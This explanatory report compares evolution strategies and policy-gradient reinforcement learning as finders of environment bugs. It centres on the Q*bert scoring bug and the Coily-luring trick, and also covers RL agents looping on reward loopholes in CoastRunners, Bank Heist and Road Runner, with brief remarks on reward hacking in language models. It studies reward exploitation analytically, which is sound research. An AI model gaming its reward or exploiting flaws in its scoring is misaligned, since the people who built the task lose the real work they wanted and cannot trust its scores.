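# Evolutionary search and policy-gradient training as finders of environment bugs

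## How evolutionary search and policy-gradient training work

Evolutionary algorithms and policy-gradient reinforcement learning are two families of methods for training a program, usually a neural network, by trial and error. Both run the program in a scored task, such as a game or simulator, and change it to raise the score. The score is the only information either gets about what the task's designers wanted, so if a mistake in the task awards points for unintended behavior, either can produce a program that exploits it. Given the same flawed environment, which is more likely to exploit the flaw?

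Evolutionary search has a stronger reputation than policy-gradient training for finding environment bugs, partly because Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a scoring bug in the Atari game Q\*bert with an evolution strategy. More recently, however, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained billion-parameter language models with an evolution strategy and reported less exploitation of the reward than under reinforcement learning. This section explains the algorithms before the report turns to the evidence, because "evolution" covers algorithms that differ from one another about as much as some of them differ from policy gradients.

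An *environment* is the game, simulator or scoring program in which a learner acts and is scored. At each step the learner receives an observation (on Atari, the last few screen images), and its *policy* is the function that uses this observation to choose an action. The policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights and written $\theta$. After each action, the environment produces a new observation and a *reward*, a number that may be zero on most steps. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of Q\*bert, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Evolutionary work mostly ignores the individual rewards and uses the return, under the name *fitness*.

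An *environment bug* is an unintended flaw in the environment's code or physics. In the Q\*bert case, the game failed to move on after the first level and kept awarding points as the character hopped around. A *loophole* is behaviour that the rules permit but the designers did not want, with no faulty code involved. Another Q\*bert policy from the same experiments kept jumping to its death so that an enemy would follow, because the kill earned enough points to win the life back. An *exploit* is a behaviour that uses either a bug or a loophole to gain score. Papers on language models usually say *reward hacking*, which *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) defines as over-optimising on "vulnerabilities in poorly defined reward functions". That term covers both bugs and loopholes. The distinction is useful for comparing search methods because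 a loophole is often close to ordinary good play (killing enemies already earns points), while any kind of behaviour might trigger a bug.

### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm randomly varies a population of candidates and builds the next generation from those that score best. In the work discussed here, each candidate is a complete set of network weights.

A *genetic algorithm* (GA) keeps and mutates individual high scorers. The one that Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, ran on Atari is deliberately bare:

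1. Create a population of about a thousand random networks, play an episode with each, and record the final game score as its fitness.
2. Keep the top few as parents and discard the rest.
3. Fill the next generation by repeatedly picking a parent at random and adding noise to all its weights, $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change.
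4. Copy the single best network of the old generation into the new one unchanged, a step known as elitism.
5. Go back to scoring, and repeat for hundreds of generations.

A mediocre network can score well by luck in a game with random elements, so Such and colleagues replayed the top ten networks of each generation for 30 extra episodes before choosing which one to copy. Many genetic algorithms also mix the weights of two parents, but theirs trained networks of more than four million weights without this step. The algorithm never computes or estimates a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the score fastest.

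An *evolution strategy* (ES) keeps one central set of weights. In each iteration it makes $\lambda$ noisy copies, called offspring, plays an episode with each, and moves the centre toward the offspring that scored best. Versions of ES differ in how they update the centre.

*Canonical ES*, the 1970s form that Chrabaszcz and colleagues revived for Atari, sorts the offspring by score and averages the noise of only the top $\mu$ of them:

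$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

After sorting, $\epsilon_1$ is the noise of the best offspring, $\epsilon_2$ that of the second best, and so on. The weights $w_j$ sum to one and fall off with the logarithm of the rank. With the main settings of 798 offspring and $\mu = 50$, the best offspring gets about 8% of the total weight, the fiftieth gets about 0.02%, and the remaining 748 get nothing. The new centre is a weighted average of the top 50, so no offspring has played a game with exactly its parameters. A genetic algorithm with elitism, by contrast, always carries forward at least one network that has itself been played and scored.

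*OpenAI ES* is the 2017 form, from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It uses all the offspring, good and bad. The algorithm draws noise in mirrored pairs, so that for every network at $\theta + \sigma\epsilon$ it also tries the one at $\theta - \sigma\epsilon$. It then replaces each score by its rank $r_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes

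$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda} r_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

An ordinary gradient optimiser, such as Adam, takes a step along $g$. If the network at $+\epsilon$ has rank 0.9 and its mirror image has rank 0.2, the pair contributes $0.9\epsilon - 0.2\epsilon = 0.7\epsilon$, a push toward the better network. Ranking discards the size of the scores, so an episode that beats the rest by a million points counts the same as one that beats them by ten. Salimans and colleagues used ranking to remove the influence of outliers, and they found that it made the search less likely to settle early on a poor solution.

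### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient training uses a policy that outputs a probability for each action, say 70% left and 30% right. The training samples actions from those probabilities and then makes the actions followed by above-average reward more likely. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the gradient in several related forms, of which the most useful is

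$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in weight space that makes that action more probable in that state. The advantage $A_t$ is the expected return after taking $a_t$ minus the policy's average return from $s_t$. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes, estimated in practice from a finite batch.

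REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of the family, plays an episode and estimates each action's advantage from the rewards that followed it, usually minus a baseline. The estimate is noisy because those rewards also depend on the other actions in the episode. Actor-critic methods such as A3C and A2C reduce the noise by training a second network, the critic, to predict the average return from each state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much the policy can gain from changing its action probabilities in one round of updates, which lets it take several steps on the same batch of episodes. REINFORCE discards each batch after one step, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes.

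The common variant for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The objective also includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, typically the one training started from.

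Q-learning methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN) are reinforcement learning but not policy-gradient methods. DQN trains a network to predict the return of each action in a given state, then takes the action with the highest prediction, perhaps with an occasional random action for exploration. It doesn't learn action probabilities, which policy-gradient methods adjust directly. A bug that DQN finds or misses is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning in general, but only weak evidence about policy gradients.

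### OpenAI ES is REINFORCE applied to parameters

Researchers disagree about whether evolution strategies (ES) are gradient-free. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies them as gradient-free policy optimisation, while Such and colleagues call ES gradient-based and reserve "gradient-free" for their genetic algorithm. Both labels are reasonable, because ES never differentiates the network but OpenAI ES still follows an estimated gradient. A short derivation shows which gradient it estimates.

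Take any random quantity $x$ with probability $p_\psi(x)$, where $\psi$ are settings under our control, and let $F(x)$ be the score that $x$ earns. To raise the expected score we need its gradient with respect to $\psi$. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\psi\, \mathbb{E}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x)\,\nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(x)\right].$$

Sampling values of $x$ and observing their scores is enough, so the score function $F$ need not be smooth or have a known formula.

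In REINFORCE, $x$ is everything that happens in an episode. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus terms for the environment's randomness. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so they vanish from the gradient, leaving $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ times the return. Subtracting a baseline from the return and crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it gives the advantage formula.

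OpenAI ES takes $x$ to be the weights themselves, drawn from a normal distribution centred on $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. For that distribution the log-gradient is $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. Averaging over $\lambda$ samples gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda} F_i\,\epsilon_i ,$$

which is the OpenAI ES update with raw scores $F_i$ where the ranks were. Chrabaszcz and colleagues go through the same steps and describe OpenAI's algorithm as equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm. The use of ranks loosens the match a little, since an offspring's rank depends on how the others did, and $g$ then no longer estimates the slope of the average raw score. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, add another caution: ES raises the average score of a whole cloud of perturbed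 networks, and the width of that cloud affects which solutions it settles on.

So dividing the methods by whether they use a gradient groups OpenAI ES with policy gradients rather than with the genetic algorithm, which is not how most people group them. Two other differences are more useful for thinking about bugs.

One difference is where the noise enters. Every evolutionary method above uses *parameter noise*, a random change to the policy's weights that stays fixed for a whole episode. Policy gradients use *action noise*, a fresh random draw each time the policy picks an action. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, point out that the two kinds of training also use different information. A policy gradient uses the derivative of the policy network to determine how to make a given action more likely, while parameter search uses only the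 score. Neither uses the slope of the reward or of the environment's dynamics, so neither gets any information about an isolated bug until an episode encounters it.

Whether noise is added to the parameters or to the actions also affects how many samples training needs. Salimans and colleagues argue that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, while the variance of the ES estimate does not depend on episode length. Vemula and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs. The bound for parameter search grows with the square of the number of weights, and the bound for action-space search grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode length. The parameter-search bound is very large for a network with millions of weights, but Salimans and colleagues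 had already argued that the raw count is misleading, because feeding a linear model every input twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder.

The other difference is how each method uses high scorers. The genetic algorithm keeps its best network unchanged. Canonical ES combines the top few dozen and discards the rest. OpenAI ES and policy gradients both take a weighted sum over all their samples and step in the resulting direction, so a single success is only one part of the update.

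### Trying an exploit and keeping it

A finished policy uses a bug only if some episode during training contained the exploit and the updates that followed made it more common, until the policy performed it with some regularity. These two stages are worth treating separately because the first depends mostly on the noise and the second mostly on the update rule.

Any method must trigger a bug before it can learn to exploit it. Salimans and colleagues observe that ES can improve only if some of its perturbed networks score better than others, and the same limit applies to policy gradients, which cannot reinforce a sequence of actions that never occurred in an episode. If triggering a bug takes a long and otherwise pointless series of moves, a training run may never perform it, however much reward the bug would have produced.

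As a control for their genetic algorithm, Such and colleagues ran random search on 13 Atari games. They generated networks at random, tested each one on the game, and reported the best, with no mutation or selection. This comes close to measuring the effect of trying many policies on its own. Random search beat the published scores of A3C on six of the games and those of DQN and OpenAI ES on three each. The comparison with A3C is uneven because its scores came from games that began at positions taken from human play. The genetic algorithm, using about the same number of game frames, beat random search on all 13 games, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. These were ordinary scores, not bugs, but they show that a broad enough range of random policies can include surprisingly good ones before any learning, and that selection improves the results considerably.

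Training can find an exploit and then lose it. A genetic algorithm that copies its best network unchanged into the next generation will keep an exploit, provided it still works in the repeated episodes used to choose the best network. An evolution strategy moves the centre of its search distribution, and the network at the new centre may not trigger the bug. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of the actions in the episode that triggered the bug, including unrelated ones, and the next batch of episodes may not trigger it again.

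Settings outside the core algorithm also affect which bugs a run exploits. Atari researchers often use *reward clipping*, which limits every reward to between -1 and 1 during training. Clipping removes most of the incentive to exploit a bug that gives a few enormous rewards. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards. If a clipped policy-gradient run misses a bug that an unclipped evolutionary run exploits, the clipping alone could explain the difference.

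This makes final scores hard to interpret. A policy that uses a bug must have both found it and kept it, but one that doesn't use the bug may never have found it, or may have hit it several times in training and then lost it. Telling those cases apart requires a record of the training episodes. Two methods could also look equally prone to exploit a bug even if one tries it a hundred times as often as the other and keeps it a hundredth as often.

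## The Q*bert scoring bug found by an evolution strategy

Q\*bert is an arcade game that Parker Brothers adapted for the Atari 2600 in 1983. The player hops a character called Q\*bert around a pyramid of cubes, and each cube changes colour when he lands on it. A round ends when every cube is the target colour. In the Atari version, according to Arcade History's *Q\*bert*, the pyramid has six rows and the player starts with four lives. Each cube turned to the target colour earns 25 points, and finishing a round earns a bonus of 3,100. Six rows make 21 cubes, so completing the first round earns about 3,600 points if the player scores no others.

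The main enemy is Coily, a snake that chases Q\*bert. Q\*bert normally loses a life if he jumps off the pyramid, unless he lands on one of the flying discs beside it. If Coily is close behind, the snake jumps after him and falls, and the player gets 500 points. So luring Coily over the edge is ordinary good play, at least when Q\*bert has a disc to land on.

### The Freiburg experiment

OpenAI ES had done well on Atari, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg wanted to know whether a much simpler evolution strategy from the 1970s could match it. They were not looking for bugs. They trained canonical ES and their own reimplementation of OpenAI ES on eight games (Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders), with three runs of each method per game. They report no policy-gradient runs of their own. Their abstract contrasts evolution strategies,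 which on some games "learn to exploit the environment", with traditional reinforcement learning, but they say they based this contrast on visual inspection of how the policies play.

Each policy was a network of about 1.7 million weights, built much like the one in DQN. It received four recent screen images and chose an action every few frames. It always took the action with the highest output, so the policy itself was deterministic. A run used 400 processors for ten hours. In each iteration, one processor tested the current centre of the search and the other 399 tested two offspring each, for a total of 798. The group also saved each run's policy after two hours or a billion game frames, whichever came first.

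Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes last up to 25,000 steps and did not end them when the agent lost a life, because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. Reinforcement-learning experiments have often ended each training episode at the first lost life, which can help an agent learn to avoid dying. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the developers of DQN and some of its successors did this.

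The Freiburg group also left rewards unclipped, which they thought drew the policies toward whatever scored the most points. In Space Invaders, the best policy hit the mother ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the policy picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to the spot where enemies appear to score points by killing them, but it couldn't detect when the invincibility had run out. Both behaviours are within the rules.

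### The two exploits

One Q\*bert policy gathers some points and then stops working on the pyramid. It waits until Coily is right next to Q\*bert, then jumps off the edge with no disc to land on, and Coily follows. It repeats this indefinitely.

In the February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained that the player lost a life with each jump but regained it through the points for killing Coily, which would make the trick a loophole. In the version they published at a conference later that year, they wrote instead that the game does not count the jump as a lost life, for reasons they could not identify, and that the trick "turned out to be a known bug". The published account is more reliable because it agrees with what players of the console game had reported. The luring trick is therefore an environment bug, and the player can repeat it without losing a life.

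The more famous exploit begins when the policy completes the first level through a particular sequence of moves. The game then fails to advance to the next round. The platforms start to blink, Q\*bert keeps hopping, seemingly at random, and the score quickly climbs to nearly a million before the step limit ends the episode. That is about 270 times the score from an ordinary first round. The researchers could not explain this exploit either.

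### One run out of three

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested every final policy on 30 games. These are the means and standard deviations of their Q\*bert scores. They sorted the runs by score, so a row does not follow a single run through training.

| | OpenAI ES, early snapshot | Canonical ES, early snapshot | OpenAI ES, end of training | Canonical ES, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,275 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
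| Middle run | 1,400 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Worst run | 1,250 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

Only one run has a mean high enough to reflect the blinking-platform bug, and even that policy usually failed to trigger it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that 22 of the 30 test games gave a low score. The mean of 263,242 is consistent with this, since it gives a total of 7.90 million points over 30 games. If eight games scored 970,000 each, they would account for 7.76 million, leaving about 6,200 for each of the other 22. The standard deviation would then be roughly 430,000, which also fits the table.

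In a typical test game, this policy was a mediocre Q\*bert player. The best OpenAI ES policy scored about twice as much in each of its 30 games.

The zeros in the table occur because the random wait at the start of each test game did not change the OpenAI ES policies' final scores. The wait lasted up to 30 do-nothing actions and was the only difference between the games. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the Atari emulator is otherwise fully deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same state. A policy with no randomness of its own can therefore play only about thirty different games of Q\*bert. For the policy that exploited the bug, the wait seems to have determined whether the bug appeared.

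This is thin evidence that canonical ES is better than OpenAI ES at finding the bug. Only one of the six runs succeeded, and if the two methods were equally good, that run was as likely to come from either. If every run had a one-in-three chance of ending up with the bug, three OpenAI ES runs would all miss it about 30% of the time. Canonical ES also had more attempts than the table shows. To choose the number of offspring to average, the group tried six values with three runs each, for a total of 18 canonical runs on Q\*bert. They do not say which run produced the luring policy.

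Even if canonical ES and OpenAI ES do differ in how readily they find the bug, the experiment doesn't show why. OpenAI ES used an advanced optimiser, weight decay and mirrored noise, and canonical ES used none of these, so the weight each method gives to its best offspring is only one possible explanation. The experiment does show that canonical ES can find the bug and retain it well enough for the final policy to trigger it in about a quarter of its test games. It doesn't give a rate for policy-gradient training, which it didn't include. The closest method it tested was OpenAI ES, whose update is closely related to REINFORCE, and those three runs ended without the bug.

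The highest mean score among the early snapshots was 8,275, far too low for any of those policies to have been triggering the blinking platforms regularly. The policy in the successful run must have learned to do so later. A shorter experiment, or one that stopped once the policies could play a few competent rounds, would have found nothing unusual about Q\*bert.

Canonical ES did not generally search more thoroughly. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs of both methods settled on diving to the bottom and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. The best canonical run averaged 2,850 points, compared with 42,055 for the usual human baseline. In Enduro, a driving game, the policies accelerated down the middle of the road and bounced back whenever they hit a rival car. The researchers think both strategies are local optima that are easy to reach and so much better than random play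 that an evolution strategy has difficulty escaping them.

On Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, all three OpenAI ES runs reached the maximum score of 21, while the three canonical ES runs averaged 21, 11.2 and −9.8. Across all eight games, canonical ES did significantly better than OpenAI ES in 9 of the 24 comparisons between runs and significantly worse in 7.

### Had any human found it?

News sites covered the preprint at the end of February 2018. The BBC, in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, reported that the program had exploited a loophole that no human player was believed to have found.

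This is wrong for the luring trick. Atari Compendium, a fan catalogue of secrets and bugs in Atari games, lists a nearly identical trick and credits it to a player named Tom E. Swingle. In that version, the player loses no life if Coily is close behind when Q\*bert jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right. According to the entry, a player can push the score past 100,000, where the counter rolls over, without leaving the first pyramid. That would take 200 jumps at 500 points each. The Freiburg policy found a variant in which Q\*bert jumps off to the left, from a cube just below the top.

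Federico gives players the same tip in *The Massive Classic Video and Computer Game Strategy and Solution Compendium (M-Z)* and guesses that it works because the game starts counting up the bonus before it subtracts the life. That half of the guide is undated, but Federico last updated the other half, *The Massive Classic Video and Computer Game Strategy and Solution Compendium (A-L)* (2003), in June of that year.

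The history of the blinking platforms is less clear. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, a member called Supergun, who had played the console version a great deal, reported never having run into the bug, but another member, FujiSkunk, had. When FujiSkunk pulled on the joystick during the end-of-level bonus to get moving early in the next round, Q\*bert would sometimes leap off the bottom of the pyramid instead. This happened often enough to convince FujiSkunk it was a fault in the game, though never reliably, and Coily always seemed to be on the board at the time. Q\*bert died too quickly for FujiSkunk to exploit the glitch or even notice the extra points. In another thread, which LS650 (2018) started, a member called Mr SQL remembered seeing the same thing once on a real console.

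These recollections deserve some caution because people posted them after watching the video. FujiSkunk's is the stronger of the two because it includes details about the trigger, and players who later worked on the bug came to similar conclusions. People had probably run into the bug over the years without realising what it was worth. Atari Compendium credits the Freiburg researchers with the glitch, but according to its *EASTER EGGS (and more!)* page, credit goes only to the earliest known published account, so this doesn't count against FujiSkunk.

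Some forum members suspected that the bug was in the emulator, not the game. The researchers had run Q\*bert through OpenAI Gym, a software library of training environments, and one member identified its emulator as an old version of Stella. A bug in Stella would still have been an environment bug, but nobody playing the cartridge on a console could have encountered it.

A month later, a player called gsampson35 reproduced the glitch on a console by following the policy's moves to the end of the level, pausing for a split second, and then moving. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention the reproduction in their published version. The pause matters because, according to Atari Compendium, anyone who copies the policy's moves exactly, on a real console or in Stella, sees a red Coily appear and end the glitched round, after which the game carries on normally. The reproduction showed that the fault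 is in the cartridge's code, although the emulator the researchers used may have allowed looser timing.

Human players can also reach such a score. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human world record of 2,400,000 for the console game as of July 2019. They note that people set Atari records over several hours of play. The Freiburg policy had to stop after 25,000 steps, so its rate of scoring is more remarkable than its total.

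The BBC also asked Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, about the bug. Davis said that he was not familiar with the console version's code, that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", and that he doubted the arcade machine would do the same. Other reports left out this context. Knight wrote in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* that even the game's creator wasn't sure what was happening. But Arcade History credits the console version to a different programmer, Dave Hampton, so Davis's puzzlement doesn't show how obscure the bug was.

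Press accounts of the method were imprecise in ways that affect the comparison with reinforcement learning. The BBC contrasted evolutionary algorithms with deep reinforcement learning, which it said imitates biological neural networks, but the Freiburg policies were also neural networks, with almost the same structure as DQN's. MIT Technology Review, in *AI can beat us at games*, said the approach keeps successful tricks and discards the rest. That is closer to a genetic algorithm than to canonical ES, which averages fifty offspring and keeps none of them intact. Business Insider wrote that the agent could rack up "unlimited points", though the policy missed the bug in most of its test games. The researchers had only compared two evolution strategies, but a reader of these reports could easily conclude that evolution had beaten reinforcement learning at finding bugs.

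### A possible cause in the game's code

The most detailed explanation of the fault comes from AtariAge member ChildOfCv, who went through the game's code in July 2020 and posted an analysis in the thread LS650 had started. The fault depends on two weaknesses that are harmless on their own.

The first is in how the game stores its data. It keeps a short list in memory of the horizontal positions it uses to draw objects moving down the pyramid, row by row. The next memory location after the list holds the countdown timer for the end-of-level bonus. If the game records a position for a row below the bottom of the pyramid, it overwrites the timer.

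The other weakness is a known quirk in Coily's movement. A counter runs down between his jumps. He picks his next square when it reaches 7 and lands there when it reaches 0. Certain events, including the end of a level, raise the counter so that he freezes for a while. If this happens after he picks a square but before he lands, the counter passes 7 a second time, he picks again, and he moves two squares instead of one.

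In the policy's sequence, Q\*bert finishes the level on the bottom row, with Coily just above him. ChildOfCv guesses that Coily then makes a double move and lands in a seventh row, although the pyramid has only six. From there, his position keeps overwriting the bonus timer, so it never reaches zero and the level never ends. Coily is stuck too, because the game can't compute a direction for him from a row that doesn't exist, and Q\*bert hops around with nothing chasing him.

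ChildOfCv called this a theory and had not yet confirmed it by watching the game's memory during the glitch. It explains why the level fails to end and why Coily vanishes from the screen, and it fits FujiSkunk's memory that Coily was always on the board beforehand. It doesn't obviously explain why the pause matters on a real console.

If the theory is right, triggering the bug takes precise timing but no long departure from normal play. Q\*bert has to finish the level on the bottom row while Coily is directly above him and partway through a move, then keep moving when most players would be waiting for the next round. Any method that learns to clear the first level, and then clears it thousands of times, finishing on different cubes with Coily in different places, would have a fair chance of meeting those conditions by accident.

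## Score loops and bugs found by reinforcement learning on Atari

Reinforcement-learning agents had been clearing rounds of Q\*bert for years before the Freiburg experiment. If any learner that clears the first round often enough can trigger the blinking-platform bug, some of those agents should have done so. Two published scores are high enough to suggest that some did, and the higher one predates the Freiburg preprint.

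### Q\*bert scores in the hundreds of thousands

The older score belongs to QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the whole spread of returns an action might lead to, not just the average. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (October 2017) describes QR-DQN and reports tests of two variants on 57 Atari games. The variants differ only in the loss function, the formula that measures prediction error. On Q\*bert, QR-DQN-0 scored 26,646 and QR-DQN-1 scored 572,510. People sometimes give roughly 24,000 as the best score before the Freiburg result, probably because an earlier agent, C51, had reached 23,784.

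The other score matters more for this comparison because it comes from a policy-gradient method. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent in which many copies of the policy play in parallel and send their games to a central learner. *IMPALA* (2018) appeared in the same month as the Freiburg preprint and lists a Q\*bert score of 351,200. The other four results in its comparison range from 10,717 to 23,152. DeepMind later reported about 409,000 for R2D2 and about 580,000 for Agent57, both value-based agents like DQN.

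*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a best score of 17,574 for QR-DQN-1, retrained with the same environment settings.

| Agent | Type of method | Q\*bert score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Value-based | 13,117 |
| C51 | Value-based | 23,784 |
| QR-DQN-0 | Value-based | 26,646 |
| QR-DQN-1 | Value-based | 572,510 |
| QR-DQN-1, trained again | Value-based | 17,574 |
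| IMPALA | Policy gradient | 351,200 |
| Canonical ES, best run | Evolution strategy | 263,242 |

Reinforcement learning had already passed half a million points on Q\*bert when the Freiburg group announced its result. But a score doesn't show how an agent played, since an agent could get this many points from the blinking platforms, from repeatedly luring Coily off the pyramid, or from very long ordinary play.

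At about 3,600 points a round, QR-DQN-1 would have needed around 160 ordinary rounds to reach its score. Its developers tested it for 500,000 frames at a time, or about 2 hours and 20 minutes of play. If a single game could last that long, the agent had 52 seconds a round, which sounds feasible. But most Atari researchers at the time stopped games after 30 minutes, which would have left it 11 seconds a round. Luring looks even less likely, because the agent would have needed over 1,100 kills at 500 points each, or one every 1.6 seconds in a half-hour game.

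The blinking-platform bug could easily produce averages this high. The Freiburg policy earned roughly 970,000 points when it triggered the bug. An agent that did the same in 58% of its games and scored 20,000 in the rest would average about 570,000. Triggering the bug in 35% of games would be enough to match IMPALA's score, and the Freiburg policy triggered it in 27%.

The gap in the scores is also evidence of the bug. Most agents in these comparisons score between 10,000 and 27,000, and none scores between 27,000 and 351,000. If agents were gradually getting better at ordinary play, you would expect some scores in between. It would also be odd for a small change in the loss function to let an agent survive 160 rounds instead of seven.

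Still, this evidence is circumstantial. "Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression" doesn't describe how its QR-DQN agent played Q\*bert, and the second training run didn't reproduce the score. The two runs of QR-DQN-1 scored within a factor of two of each other in most other games, but differed by a factor of 33 on Q\*bert. That looks like the result of a behaviour that only some runs find by chance, as happened in Freiburg. A recording of one high-scoring game, or a log of the round in which it ended, would settle the question.

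How researchers choose which score to report also matters. QR-DQN's developers paused training after every million frames, tested the agent, and reported the best result so far. Over 200 million frames, that gives the agent about 200 chances to get a high score. It could have used the bug in one test and lost it by the next without changing the reported score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested only the policy at the end of each run, so that policy had to still use the bug. The high scores are therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can find the bug than that it can keep using it.

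### Loops within the rules

The evidence that reinforcement learning finds loopholes is much firmer, because researchers have watched agents use them. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and a variant of it. On some games the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small but steady reward, and then repeated it for the rest of training. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out. It did something very similar in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

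These loops, like the ones the evolution strategies settled on in Seaquest and Enduro, are easy to reach and hard to leave. They also produced poor scores, so an exploit may earn less than playing properly would. In Kangaroo, for example, the agent collected easy rewards on the first level instead of moving on to the second.

Rainbow is value-based, so these cases provide little evidence about policy gradients. The best-known loop, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, doesn't provide much either. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that an agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average.

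OpenAI called its CoastRunners agent only an "RL agent" and never named the algorithm. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story without naming it either, and describes CoastRunners as an Atari game. It was a web game that OpenAI ran through a software platform called Universe. CoastRunners is a good example of a loophole, but it isn't evidence for or against policy gradients until someone identifies the method.

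Road Runner is a better case because both the game and the algorithm are known. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on it with A3C, a policy-gradient method, without clipping rewards. The agent learned to die at a precise moment so that it could replay part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second.

In a small grid version of the boat race, the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent trained with PPO on this reward finds the exploit by itself. To get well-behaved agents as a starting point, the researchers had to train them on a hidden measure of true performance instead.

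Policy-gradient agents can also find things that their developers don't know about. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained a PPO agent on a game in which the player explores a maze of rooms and collects keys. They started its episodes near the end of a recorded human game and moved the starting point back as it improved. The finished agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording. It used a key that reappears after enough time has passed, which let it take a different route from the human's.

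It is unclear whether this was a bug. In the notes to their code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, the developers called the key "a flaw in the emulator", but in the paper Salimans and Chen called it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about. Either way, PPO found it and kept it. Starting partway through the game helped PPO a lot, because it didn't have to complete a long sequence of moves by chance.

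### Settings that affect who finds the bug

Comparing these agents with the Freiburg policies means comparing whole training setups, and several of the settings matter for the Q\*bert bug.

Toromanoff and colleagues use Bowling to illustrate the effect of reward clipping. Ten strikes in a row earn one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking the pins down one by one earns many separate rewards of 1. The agent therefore learns to avoid strikes and spares.

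Clipping would similarly make an agent less likely to keep using the luring trick in Q\*bert. Killing Coily is normally worth as much as turning 20 cubes, but after clipping it is worth the same as turning one. The agent then has little reason to wait beside the edge for Coily when it could be hopping on cubes.

The blinking platforms are different because they give points over thousands of steps. Even if the points came in lumps of 500, a full game would include nearly 2,000 rewards. After clipping, their total would still be far more than that of an ordinary round, which has 21 cubes and a bonus. Clipping probably reduces the advantage of using this bug without removing it, and it shouldn't make the bug much harder to find. QR-DQN followed DQN's training procedure, which includes clipping, so if QR-DQN-1 used the bug, clipping didn't prevent it. Clipping would affect an evolution strategy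 even less, since an episode with the bug would still rank first.

Ending training episodes at the first lost life probably makes the blinking-platform bug slightly easier to find. The bug doesn't require Q\*bert to die, and an agent that learns to avoid dying will finish more rounds and get more chances to trigger it. The effect on the luring trick depends on which of the two Freiburg accounts is right. If each jump loses a life, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote in their preprint, the episode would end at the first jump and the agent would never learn to repeat the trick. If the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, as they wrote in the later version, the setting wouldn't interfere.

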